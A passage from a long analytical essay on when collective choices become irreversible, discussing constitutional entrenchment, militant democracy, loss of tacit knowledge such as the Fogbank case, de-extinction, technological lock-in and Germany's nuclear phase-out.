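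The social theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses and the mast to explain why it can be rational to bind oneself. He later became more doubtful about applying it to constitutions, because the people who write them mostly bind others, including political opponents and people not yet born. Ulysses also had a crew who untied him once the danger had passed, whereas an eternity clause never expires.

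Holmes's argument supports entrenching rules that people need in order to change their minds. Entrenching the date of the next election removes one choice but protects many others, while entrenching a tax rate protects none. Article 79(3) seems to go further than this argument can justify, since people can still reconsider in a country without federal states. Its defenders can reply that dividing power makes it harder for one party to take control of everything. Hohnerlein puts the burden of proof on those who want the protection. They should be able to give their opponents a reason, beyond the claim that their position is correct, why it deserves a formal advantage.

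The legal philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli would define democracy so that a country qualifies only if its constitution rules out abolishing democracy by democratic means. Lagerspetz points out that the United States would then not be a democracy, because a constitutional amendment could in principle establish a dictatorship, while Germany might still qualify. That conclusion is hard to accept, and the definition gives the text of a constitution too much importance compared with the other means to reconsider.

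Even rigid texts can change in meaning as long as people interpret them. When the German parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples by ordinary law in 2017, some lawyers said this breached the constitution because the framers had decided otherwise. Others, as Hohnerlein recounts, argued that the meaning of the constitution's guarantee of marriage had changed. The Basic Law also provides, in Article 146, for its own replacement by a constitution that the German people freely adopt.

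### Kelsen against Loewenstein

This leaves open what democrats should do when a majority wants to abolish democracy. Dreier's *Kelsens Demokratietheorie* counts Kelsen among the few Weimar constitutional lawyers who were convinced democrats. Yet in 1932, the year before Hitler took power, Kelsen argued that a democracy that tries to maintain itself against the will of the majority, especially by force, has already ceased to be one. He thought democrats had to stay loyal to their flag even when the ship was sinking, and hope that the ideal of freedom would return. He later accepted that a democracy may use force against people who try to overthrow it by force, but this does not cover a lawful vote to abolish democracy.

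Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who emigrated to the United States after losing his post in 1933, took the opposite position in his article "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" (1937). He described fascism as a technique for taking power that succeeded because democracies let their enemies use democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. He recommended laws against party militias, political uniforms and, where necessary, entire parties, and accepted that democracies might have to suspend some fundamental rights temporarily. West Germany later adopted much of this approach, and its Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

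Vote B, the indefinite suspension of elections, shows the difficulty with both positions. On Kelsen's principles, opponents may campaign against the proposal but may not use force to stop a majority that wants it. If they lose, they must wait. The Americans who lost in 2000 had an election to wait for, but after Vote B the losers could only hope that the government would name a date. Loewenstein would act earlier, if necessary by banning the party behind the proposal. But someone must then have the power to overrule the voters, and the voters may be unable to remove that person or body either.

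Defending the means to reconsider by force can also destroy them. Przeworski mentions Algeria, where the authorities cancelled the second round of the parliamentary elections in early 1992 because Islamists seemed likely to win. Supporters of the cancellation feared that an Islamist government would never hold another free election. Nobody can know whether they were right, but the army did take away the voters' power to choose a government, and the civil war that followed killed, by many estimates, more than 100,000 people.

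Lagerspetz avoids the problem by denying that democratic procedure alone settles whether a decision binds anyone. A sincere democrat may accept an unelected transitional government committed to holding elections, and need not accept an elected one committed to suppressing democracy. In Vote B, this would support a narrower remedy than banning a party. For example, a court could let the majority postpone elections for a year but not let the government choose the date. Voters who wanted a pause because of an emergency would get one, and they would also get another vote. Lagerspetz thinks that Kelsen's theory allows, and perhaps requires, institutions that review majority decisions, so Kelsen might have accepted such a ruling. He would still have faced his original problem if the majority ignored it.

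### When the rights remain but the alternatives do not

Critics can object that a society may keep every formal right and still have nothing left to decide. Andrae describes an extreme case in which later generations are allowed to repeal a decision, but the cost leaves them with no usable option. For example, a country might pledge all its revenue to foreign creditors for decades and then hold free elections in which every party has to propose the same budget.

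Alternatives can also disappear for only part of a society. Lagerspetz imagines a community of ten in which the same six people outvote the same four on every question. The four can speak, make proposals and vote, but since they never win, they might as well have no vote. No one has entrenched anything, and the community as a whole can still reconsider any decision.

Hohnerlein accepts that political decisions have irreversible physical and social effects, but argues that democracies have to tolerate these effects, while legal barriers to change need a special justification. One reason is that an earlier majority deliberately imposes legal barriers on later people. But intention seems a weak basis for the distinction, since the conservative government in Persson and Svensson's model also means to restrict its successor when it borrows.

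A better standard is breadth, or how many decisions people lose their say in. People who inherit radioactive waste can still decide where to store it, what to tax and whom to elect, while people who no longer have elections have lost their say in all of these at once. By this standard, debts that consume the entire budget remove the means to reconsider, but the waste does not. The four permanent losers have also lost the means to reconsider, even though their society hasn't.

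Some people would sacrifice the means to reconsider to save the alternatives themselves. The philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether societies might need to suspend democratic institutions in favour of a benevolent tyrant to avert a catastrophe. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?* (2020), an article on conflicts over sustainability, rejects this because of the danger of arbitrary rule, but leaves room for occasionally suspending majority rule. Jonas's tyrant might preserve forests and a stable climate for later generations, but those generations would have no say in how to use them, and no remedy if the tyrant turned out not to be benevolent.

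### Who judges that the means are gone

Przeworski asks who is to decide that a democracy is committing suicide, and gives no general answer. His own test is clear in principle, yet researchers have disagreed for thirty years about how to classify Russia and Venezuela. Small changes are particularly hard to judge. Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey both made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote. Both spoke of extending political rights but obviously hoped to gain votes. The change helped Erdoğan and hurt Berlusconi, so someone judging by motives would condemn both, while someone judging by results would condemn only Erdoğan.

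The best evidence that people can remove a government is that it loses an election and leaves office, but this may not happen for decades. Botswana's ruling party had governed since independence in 1966. In 2000, Przeworski and three colleagues declined to classify the country as a democracy because the party had not yet lost an election. The party lost in 2024 and handed over power within days. Evidence that people cannot remove a government, such as its refusal to leave after losing, usually comes too late for voters to act on it.

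Courts can act sooner, although a government that threatens the means to reconsider may also have chosen the judges. In 2017, Germany's Constitutional Court refused to ban the far-right NPD. It found that the party wanted to abolish the democratic order but had no realistic prospect of succeeding. Requiring a realistic prospect of success protects small parties from overzealous judges, but it also makes courts wait until a party is dangerous, when banning it may be much harder.

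Przeworski cites evidence from Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik that voters may tolerate breaches of democratic rules in return for outcomes they value. A government's supporters may therefore knowingly give up some of their power to remove it later because they think the exchange is worthwhile.

Examining what a proposal removes is more helpful than guessing at the motives behind it. Vote B fails this test on its wording alone, because it leaves nobody outside the government with an enforceable right to an election on any date. Gradual erosion, as in Hungary, is much harder to judge this way, since each law may look harmless by itself.

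### How the four votes come out

Vote A, to dismantle the nuclear power stations, is only costly to reverse. The country keeps its elections, its free press and its power to build new stations, however expensive rebuilding turns out to be. Guggenberger and Offe would have worried more about the earlier decision to build the reactors.

Vote B is the clearest foreclosing choice of the four because the people bound by it can no longer make the government undo it. The test concerns their power, so it does not matter that the government could undo the decision in an afternoon. The size and sincerity of the majority do not matter either, because the people who voted for the decision may regret it in ten years.

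Vote D is foreclosing too, even if the constitution guarantees free elections and free speech. People could still replace their government and change ordinary laws, but they could not correct the constitution itself, including any mistake in its rules about who may vote. Holmes's argument would support protecting a short list of democratic procedures, but not an entire text regardless of what it contains. The AI system also prevents people from appointing different judges or adopting a new constitution, both of which Germans can still do under their eternity clause.

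On this view, Vote C, which closes the last institutes for a technical skill and destroys their archive, counts as costly to reverse, because every part of the means to reconsider survives. The exception is if the society needs the skill to reconsider decisions in general, for example if only these people could check that voting machines count correctly. Calling the vote costly to reverse is uncomfortable, because a later parliament could vote unanimously to recover the skill, pay for new institutes and still fail, with no one left who knows how the work was done.

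## The view that the line is the destruction of what cannot be rebuilt

Some environmental philosophers and lawyers think a collective choice is foreclosing when it destroys something that nobody can rebuild, even if the choice costs little and leaves every democratic right intact. They think such losses differ in kind from those that are expensive to reverse. A parliament, for example, might have the money and power to try to recover a lost skill and still fail.

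Sunstein offers this as a second conception of irreversibility, alongside option value. An economist can treat the extinction of tigers as a very large cost and try to estimate it. Sunstein accepts such estimates but thinks they leave out what people mean by calling the extinction irreversible, which is that tigers are unlike anything people could have instead, including money. Philosophers call goods incommensurable when no single scale captures the value of all of them.

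People will pay only so much to protect an endangered animal, and they take some precautions for their children but not every possible one, so Sunstein does not claim that tigers are infinitely valuable. People can trade one good for another without thinking that the two are the same sort of thing. Someone who regarded a friendship as equivalent to a sum of money would have misunderstood friendship, even if they never sold one.

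Sunstein draws here on environmental ethics. In *Green Political Theory* (1992), Robert Goodin rejected the idea that one thing can replace any other as long as it gives people enough satisfaction. He argued that part of a wild river's value comes from its origin and history, so an artificial watercourse would not replace it, however pretty. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people properly value different things in different ways, and that a price expresses only one of those ways.

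The US Supreme Court came close to this view in 1987, when it remarked that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". But in the same case it refused to let judges presume that environmental harm is always irreparable. Sunstein's second conception, uniqueness, also stops short of a rule. Option value implies that a government should pay a premium for flexibility, whereas uniqueness implies only that it should think about a loss in a certain way. Precautions can also destroy unique things. A tidal power station might help save coral reefs by replacing fossil fuels, but ruin a unique estuary.

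### A test of surviving information

A government needs a more exact test than uniqueness to know whether it can undo a loss. One possible test is whether a record of the lost thing survives, along with people or machines able to use that record to rebuild it. The record can be a document, a specimen, a frozen cell or the training of a craftsman.

Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan have put up new buildings and taken down the old ones every twenty years or so since the seventh century, apart from a long interruption during civil wars. Each demolition destroys nothing they need for the next rebuilding. Egyptian hieroglyphs are the opposite case, because thousands of inscriptions survived but nobody could read them for some fourteen centuries, until Jean-François Champollion worked out the script in the 1820s. Whether something can be rebuilt therefore depends on who is there to interpret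 the record, and a superintelligence might understand traces that mean nothing to human experts.

Small gaps in a record can matter a great deal. Suppose the surviving instructions for a manufacturing process omit six settings, each with ten possible values. If workers can adjust one setting at a time and see whether the product improves, they need at most 60 trials. If they see no improvement until all six are right, they may need a million. In either case they need some way of recognising a good product.

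### Whether people could forget how to make nuclear weapons

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons would be uninvented, in an important though qualified sense, if design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors. They were disputing strategists' frequent claim that nobody can uninvent these weapons.

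Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines*, a book that includes a version of the article. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Explicit knowledge that is widely stored will last unless there is a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person through practice, so it could be lost if nobody practiced it for perhaps two generations. Later engineers would still have the textbooks, diagrams and even old warheads to examine, but they would have to reinvent the skills needed to build a bomb from them.

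Much of the evidence comes from the first atomic bomb. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new arrivals at the Los Alamos laboratory five lectures on what physicists already knew. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by then. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because the remaining work would be too easy. The laboratory needed more than two years and several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

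Other countries then tried to copy the American bomb. As Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to reproduce it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb, and its design differed significantly.

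The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. American designers simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines of code, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and the number was falling.

The comparison of dates is the weakest part of this case. Soviet engineers had to produce plutonium in a country the war had devastated, so nobody can tell how much of the four years they spent acquiring skills they lacked. Designers also have some motive to think their own judgement indispensable. The history of Los Alamos is more convincing, because most of the work still remained even though the physics was largely settled at the start.

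But the same history shows people acquiring the missing skills within a few years. MacKenzie concedes that a later team would know from earlier programmes how hard the task was, and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. It might also find a simpler route to a crude bomb. Losing tacit knowledge makes rebuilding slow and uncertain, but not impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, which would also require governments to dismantle the materials and institutions of the weapons complex and change what the weapons mean to people.

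Even when people successfully reinvent a lost skill, they may be unable to confirm that it matches the original. Some modern archaeologists believe they have recovered the skill of Stone Age flint knappers, but they have no Stone Age knappers to compare themselves with. Sunstein notes a similar problem with irreparable losses in general, where a remedy is sometimes possible but is not enough, or outsiders can never know whether it is enough.

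### The warhead material that came out too pure

The United States unintentionally tested this argument with a classified material, code-named Fogbank, used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The government dismantled the plant that had made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

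*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained. The agency knew about the risk and planned two years of trial production in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. The agency also moved money away from the pilot plant for a time. In 2000 it considered developing a substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again.

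In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort named Code Blue failed to meet the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The overrun was $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* gives the technical explanation, citing a Los Alamos journal. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but their modern version produced a purer material than the old one. The warhead turned out to need the missing impurity, so they changed the process to put it back. If the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, interviewing them would not have solved the problem, because the information was in the routine practices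 of a plant that no longer existed.

NNSA rejected the claim that it had forgotten how to make FOGBANK. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting a complex production line, although it admitted that staff departures had made this harder. The auditors also blamed poor management, and GAO observes that the late opening of the new plant matches the programme's delay almost exactly. The $69 million therefore cannot be attributed to lost knowledge alone. It also excludes what the agency had already planned to spend on recovering the material.

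The agency did recover Fogbank, about eight years after deciding to. It had some records, a pilot plant, old warheads containing the original material, and the budget of a nuclear superpower. A country that had destroyed its archive would start with much less. Good records seem to help a great deal. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that workers at the closed Rocky Flats plant documented every step in making plutonium cores for warheads, and that engineers still rely on those documents. Writing everything down takes little effort while the people who do the work are still there.

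### Wolves with twenty edits

Living things seem well suited to the surviving-information test, because DNA is a record that cells can use. On 7 April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. According to Scientific American, its scientists had read the DNA in two fossils, a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. They made 20 edits to 14 genes in cells from a grey wolf, moved the edited DNA into wolf eggs and implanted the embryos in domestic dogs. Three white pups were born.

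The genomes of the dire wolf and the grey wolf are 99.5 per cent identical but still differ in about 12.2 million places, as a geneticist points out in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. Colossal made 20 edits, or roughly one for every 600,000 differences. Many of the differences probably have little effect, and the company chose edits that would change size and coat. Even so, its chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, described the animals as "grey wolves with 20 edits" and said that nobody can bring back something identical to an extinct species. The company still maintained that it had brought back the dire wolf, arguing that species are a human construct.

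The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the main international body of experts on wild dogs and wolves, denied in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the pups were dire wolves or even adequate substitutes. It saw no evidence that they differed in bodily form from grey wolves. Nobody knows how dire wolves behaved, and the mammoths and giant ground sloths they lived among are also extinct. The zoologist Philip Seddon, who led work on international guidelines for de-extinction, told the Science Media Centre that extinction is still permanent for now.

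Colossal has since produced two more pups, as National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals* (2026) reported on 1 December. The five animals descend from only two grey wolves, whereas the company's ideal for a breeding population is fifty. Both founders were male. One pup looks female but has no working ovaries, so the pack cannot yet reproduce.

A deeper objection to the test itself is that extinction ends a lineage and does not merely erase genetic information. The biologist Andrew Davinack and the biochemist Charlotte Daniels make this argument in a paper that Nield (2026) describes in *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction*. Even a perfect genome would be a partial snapshot of one animal. A species also includes variation among many individuals and a long history of adapting to its surroundings.

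A record larger than one genome would answer part of this objection. It would have to cover a whole population and, for many animals, what parents teach their young. From 2001, conservationists used ultralight aircraft to lead captive-bred whooping cranes from Wisconsin to Florida, because the birds had no elders to show them the way. With enough genomes, habitat and patience, people could in principle supply both the population and the teaching.

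The rest of the objection is about history, so more information can't answer it. If a species is a continuous line of descent, a perfect copy made after a gap is something new, as Goodin's artificial river would be. Davinack and Daniels see more promise in preserved cells or embryos, which keep some biological continuity. Scientists cloned the extinct Pyrenean ibex from frozen cells in 2003, though the animal soon died. Those cells are worth more than a complete printout of the same DNA to people who care about descent, but people who mainly want a large predator in a forest may need neither.

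### What an institution does not write down

In 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology since the 1970s. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by voting money for it. The office was cheap, at around $20 million a year, and its hundreds of published reports are still online. In 2019 a House bill included $6 million to restart it, but the final budget did not.

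Almost everything survives on paper except the know-how of the roughly 140 people who worked there. They knew how to put together an advisory panel of people who disagreed and how to word a finding so that both parties would use it. Most have presumably retired. A new staff could learn from the old reports what the office concluded, but they would find less about how it kept the trust of a board divided equally between Republicans and Democrats.

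New staff could probably acquire these skills within a few years, as the first staff did. Congress's auditors have also produced technology assessments since 2002, which gives Congress a partial substitute. The closure looks easy to reverse, and it has lasted mainly because too few members of Congress have wanted to reverse it.

USAID, the American agency for foreign aid, is a harder case. It employed more than 10,000 people, most of them abroad. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed or suspended nearly all of them and cancelled more than four-fifths of the agency's programmes. On 1 July the State Department took over what remained. In March an official had told headquarters staff to shred or burn classified documents and personnel files. The administration said these were mostly copies.

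There seems to be no official estimate of what rebuilding USAID would cost. The agency had cost roughly $1.7 billion a year to run, not counting the aid itself, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of starting again. A new agency would have to recruit and train staff in dozens of countries, and many of USAID's former contractors have dismissed their specialists.

Some of the loss is permanent. USAID had paid for health surveys in poor countries since the 1980s, and in 2025 it stopped paying. Other donors kept some of them going. Where a survey did not take place, a later government can run a new one, but it cannot measure what children weighed in 2025.

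Paper records also leave out much of what made the agency work. A local employee may know which official will answer the telephone, or which clinic reports stock it does not have. Patients and foreign ministries relied on the agency because it had shown up for decades. This tacit knowledge and trust are spread across many people, some of whom never worked for the agency, so rehiring the staff would restore only part of them.

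The surviving-information test overlooks trust. Even if a later government found every file and rehired every employee, foreign partners would still know that an American administration can close the agency within months, and they would plan accordingly. That knowledge, rather than any missing information, would keep them from trusting the new agency as they had trusted the old one. The new agency could earn that trust only by staying open long enough to restore their confidence.

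### How much a loss has to matter

Critics can object that every loss is unique. Sunstein grants that if someone destroys a rock or a refrigerator, that particular one is gone forever. The surviving-information test excludes the refrigerator, because the factory has the plans. But it does not exclude trivial losses such as the arrangement of pebbles on a beach before the last storm, which nobody recorded and nobody could restore. Without some measure of importance, nearly everything people do would count as foreclosing.

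Sunstein suggests that irreversibility makes a serious loss worse but does not make a trivial one serious. People take no special precautions against losing their wisdom teeth, for example, though the loss is permanent. Irreversibility also matters only when the change is for the worse. MacKenzie and Spinardi would welcome the loss of bomb-making skills, even if it were permanent. But if the size and direction of the change matter this much, as Sunstein recognises, a principle about irreversible harm becomes part of a broader principle about significant harm. An economist could then fairly say that this view also distinguishes choices by their cost.

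Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the importance of a loss determines how much people should give up to avoid it, while the possibility of rebuilding determines whether they can wait and repair it later. Most people would miss a major bridge more than an obscure species of moth, but a city can replace the bridge and so correct its mistake.

Proponents of this view still need a way to measure importance. They could count how much else depends on a thing, which would rank the skill of making vaccines far above a technique for lacquering boxes. But this undervalues whatever people love for its own sake, such as the Javan rhinoceros. They could instead find out what people would give up to keep the thing. Sunstein thinks governments cannot avoid putting at least an implicit price on such things, and asks only that they understand what they are pricing. But the people who will live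 longest with a loss cannot be consulted, because they are not yet born.

A rough judgement is often enough, because keeping a record usually costs far less than keeping the thing itself. A government can copy an archive or freeze tissue samples without settling exactly how much they matter. But people may then feel freer to destroy the original, even though frozen cells are a poor substitute for a living population. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group fears that talk of reversing extinction will make protecting living species seem less urgent.

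### What the four votes would destroy

Vote A, to dismantle the nuclear power stations, is only costly to reverse. Designs survive, and engineers in other countries build and run reactors. But the country's own crews will retire, so a later parliament should be wary of assuming that the country can build stations again because it did before.

Votes B and D are a problem for this view because neither immediately destroys anything. After elections are suspended, officials still know how to run one and the ballot boxes are in storage. After the AI system takes charge of the constitution, lawyers could still draft an amendment in an afternoon. Both votes would therefore count as reversible under this test, even though people could know exactly what they wanted back and have no way to get it. Defenders might reply that self-government is a tacit skill too, and that a country where nobody under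 seventy has counted votes or conceded defeat would have to learn it again. That reply is plausible, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Vote B in its first year.

The view works best for Vote C, which closes the last institutes for a technical skill and destroys their archive. If the skill matters, this is a foreclosing choice, but it becomes one only years after the vote. The former staff still know how to do the work, and for some years a parliament that changed its mind could rehire them and have them train successors. Each retirement makes that harder. Once the last of them has died, a later parliament can only pay people to reinvent the skill, and those people may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded.

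## The view that rising reversal costs mark the line

A country that regrets Vote C can rehire the institutes' former staff in the first year, but not forty years later. Some writers on technology think this rise in the reversal cost matters more than how high the cost is at any one date. They worry most about choices that are easy to undo now but become harder to undo every year, because people usually discover their mistakes late.

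On this view, a choice is foreclosing if its reversal cost keeps growing faster than the society's ability to bear it. If the cost is steady or falling, the choice is only costly to reverse, because people who regret it can wait to reverse it until they are richer or have better tools. Few authors state the test in quite this form. It combines an economic model of how technologies come to dominate markets with a dilemma that a British scholar of technology policy described in 1980.

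### How a small lead becomes permanent

Economists say a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once slightly more drivers keep to one side, the others have good reason to join them, and soon everyone does. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one.

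Arthur's model has two technologies, A and B. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but their order of arrival is random. Each buyer takes whichever technology is worth more at that moment and keeps it.

Suppose that buyers value the technology they naturally prefer at 10 and the other at 5, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value for everyone who comes later. A short run might look like this:

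| Buyer | Natural preference | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 15 | 12 | A | 5 |

The fifth buyer settles the outcome by putting A three ahead. From then on, even people who prefer B do better with A, so each of them adds to A's lead. Before anyone has bought anything, A has a one in two chance of taking the whole market. That chance rises to two in three with a lead of one and five in six with a lead of two, and with a lead of three A is certain to take the market.

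The sixth buyer would still have chosen B for a subsidy of just over 1. The seventh would have needed more than 3, and a twentieth buyer with the same preference more than 29. To restore B, a government would have to pay one buyer after another until B caught up, so its total bill would grow roughly with the square of A's lead. In the published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such an outcome.

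Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so other sources of electricity keep their share of the market. Railway gauges fit the model better. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a gauge is worth more to a railway if its neighbours use it too. Technologies that improve with use also fit. In *Backing the Wrong Horse*'s simulations, faster learning made the market settle sooner and increased the chance that it would settle on an inferior technology. The study's real-world example is the light water reactor, which came to dominate nuclear power worldwide despite growing evidence that other designs were better.

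### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge applied a similar idea to government in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). An essay in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the best-known statement of his dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

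The cost rises partly because people build their lives and businesses around a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it and obstruct attempts to control it. Forecasts can have a similar effect. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, planners who expect demand for electricity to grow may build large power stations just in case. Consumers then use the extra supply, which makes the forecast seem right.

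Collingridge's "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, is close to reversal cost. He found that technologies are hard to correct if they come in large units, take long to build, need a lot of capital and depend on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. He recommended technologies made of many small units, even though this sacrifices economies of scale. He also preferred options with low fixed costs if nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost.

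The dilemma does not always hold, because people sometimes foresee the harm. American public health experts warned against leaded petrol in 1925, when replacing it would have been fairly easy, but companies sold it for decades. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would gain influence.

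### A comparison of growth rates

Suppose that undoing a choice would cost 1 per cent of a year's national income today, and that this cost grows by 7 per cent a year while the economy grows by 2 per cent. The cost as a share of national income then grows by about 4.9 per cent a year (1.07 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 1.049) and doubles roughly every 14 and a half years. Another choice would cost 5 per cent of national income to undo, but that cost grows by only 1 per cent a year.

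| Years from now | Burden if the cost starts at 1% and grows 7% a year | Burden if the cost starts at 5% and grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 10.9% | 3.1% |

After 28 years, the choice that was cheaper to undo has become the more expensive one.

If people would give up at most 8 per cent of a year's income to reverse the fast-growing choice, they have about 43 years to do it, the time the cost takes to double three times. If they would give up twice as much, they gain only another 14 and a half years. The growth of the cost can therefore matter more than its size.

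The other half of the comparison, drawn from Collingridge's dilemma, is how long people need to discover the harm and agree to act. Asbestos can cause cancer as much as fifty years after someone breathes it in. If a choice caused harm that slowly, a society might not learn of its mistake within the 43 years.

The result depends heavily on the forecast. If the reversal cost grew by 3 per cent a year instead of 7, the burden would take 71 years to double, and at 2 per cent it would not grow. Nobody can predict such costs to within a few percentage points over several decades.

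In Arthur's model, the cost of reversal doesn't grow by a steady percentage either. When A's lead rises from 100 to 200, the cost of restoring B roughly quadruples, but when the lead rises from 1,000 to 1,100, the cost grows by only about a fifth. If buyers arrive at a constant rate, an economy that grows by a fixed percentage eventually catches up with the cost. Increasing returns can therefore keep a choice in place for generations even though it doesn't count as foreclosing under the growth-rate test.

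### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's nuclear exit gives some idea of how a reversal cost can change over time. The phase-out law that parliament passed in the summer of 2011, after Fukushima, immediately withdrew eight reactors' right to operate and set closing dates for the other nine. Repealing the law that autumn would have cost very little, at least for the nine still running. Because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, parliament let the last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, run a few months past their deadline, until 15 April 2023.

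A restart then required a change in the law, new fuel, safety reviews and trained crews. Dismantling the plants added to these requirements. The authorities approved dismantling for Neckarwestheim 2 in April 2023, Isar 2 in March 2024 and Emsland in September 2024. In October 2025, demolition crews blew up both cooling towers at Gundremmingen, a Bavarian plant whose last reactor had closed in 2021.

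Before the 2025 election, the Christian Democrats promised to examine whether a restart was still possible at reasonable expense, given how far dismantling had gone. Their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats dropped the promise. In January 2026 the new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the exit a serious strategic mistake, but his government did not move to reverse it. *歐洲能源變局* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, says that the far-right AfD proposed a restart in March and notes that people had once regarded the exit as irreversible.

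In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts wrote to the German government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", as World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reported. Vesti.az's *Немецкие атомщики призвали Мерца вернуть в строй закрытые АЭС*, which relays a report in the German newspaper Bild, adds that they said Germany still had the sites, equipment and qualified staff. The three plants had produced about 32 terawatt-hours a year, enough for some nine million households.

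*Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a German opinion piece, discusses a study that estimated a return to nuclear power would take four years, but argues that the costs would exceed the benefits. The plants' owners don't want to restart them either, and EnBW, which owns Neckarwestheim, has described dismantling its reactors as practically irreversible. None of these parties is neutral, since former managers may want to see their life's work continue and the owners have already planned and budgeted for demolition.

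The debate was still going on at the end of the year. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported in November that experts were calling for a new direction in German energy policy. On 4 December, Heatmap's *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany's course as the big open question.

Germany could also return to nuclear power by building new reactors, so the cost of doing that sets an upper limit on the cost of reversing the exit. The limit is high. Flamanville 3 in France took 17 years from the start of construction to its first delivery of electricity, and cost about four times the original estimate. But dismantling an old German reactor does not make a new one more expensive, except through the loss of experienced people. The cost of reversing the exit therefore rises steeply for some years and then levels off. Germany is losing the cheaper option of restarting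 its old reactors, and a government that wants to use it has to decide soon, but the exit as a whole is costly to reverse rather than foreclosing.

### Waste that becomes harder to retrieve

In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) calls a nuclear technology reversible only if people can stop developing and using it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. Bergen concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree and depends on the technology and its context. Germany met the first condition in 2023 but not the second, since its nuclear waste remains.

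Most countries with nuclear power plan to bury their most dangerous waste hundreds of metres underground. The cost of retrieving it rises in stages, by design. A scale that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency published in 2011 begins with waste packages in a store, where a crane can lift them out. Workers then place the packages in underground cells, seal the cells, seal whole sections of the repository and finally close the shafts. After that, retrieval would require new mining. Each stage makes retrieval harder but also reduces the need for people to guard and maintain the waste.

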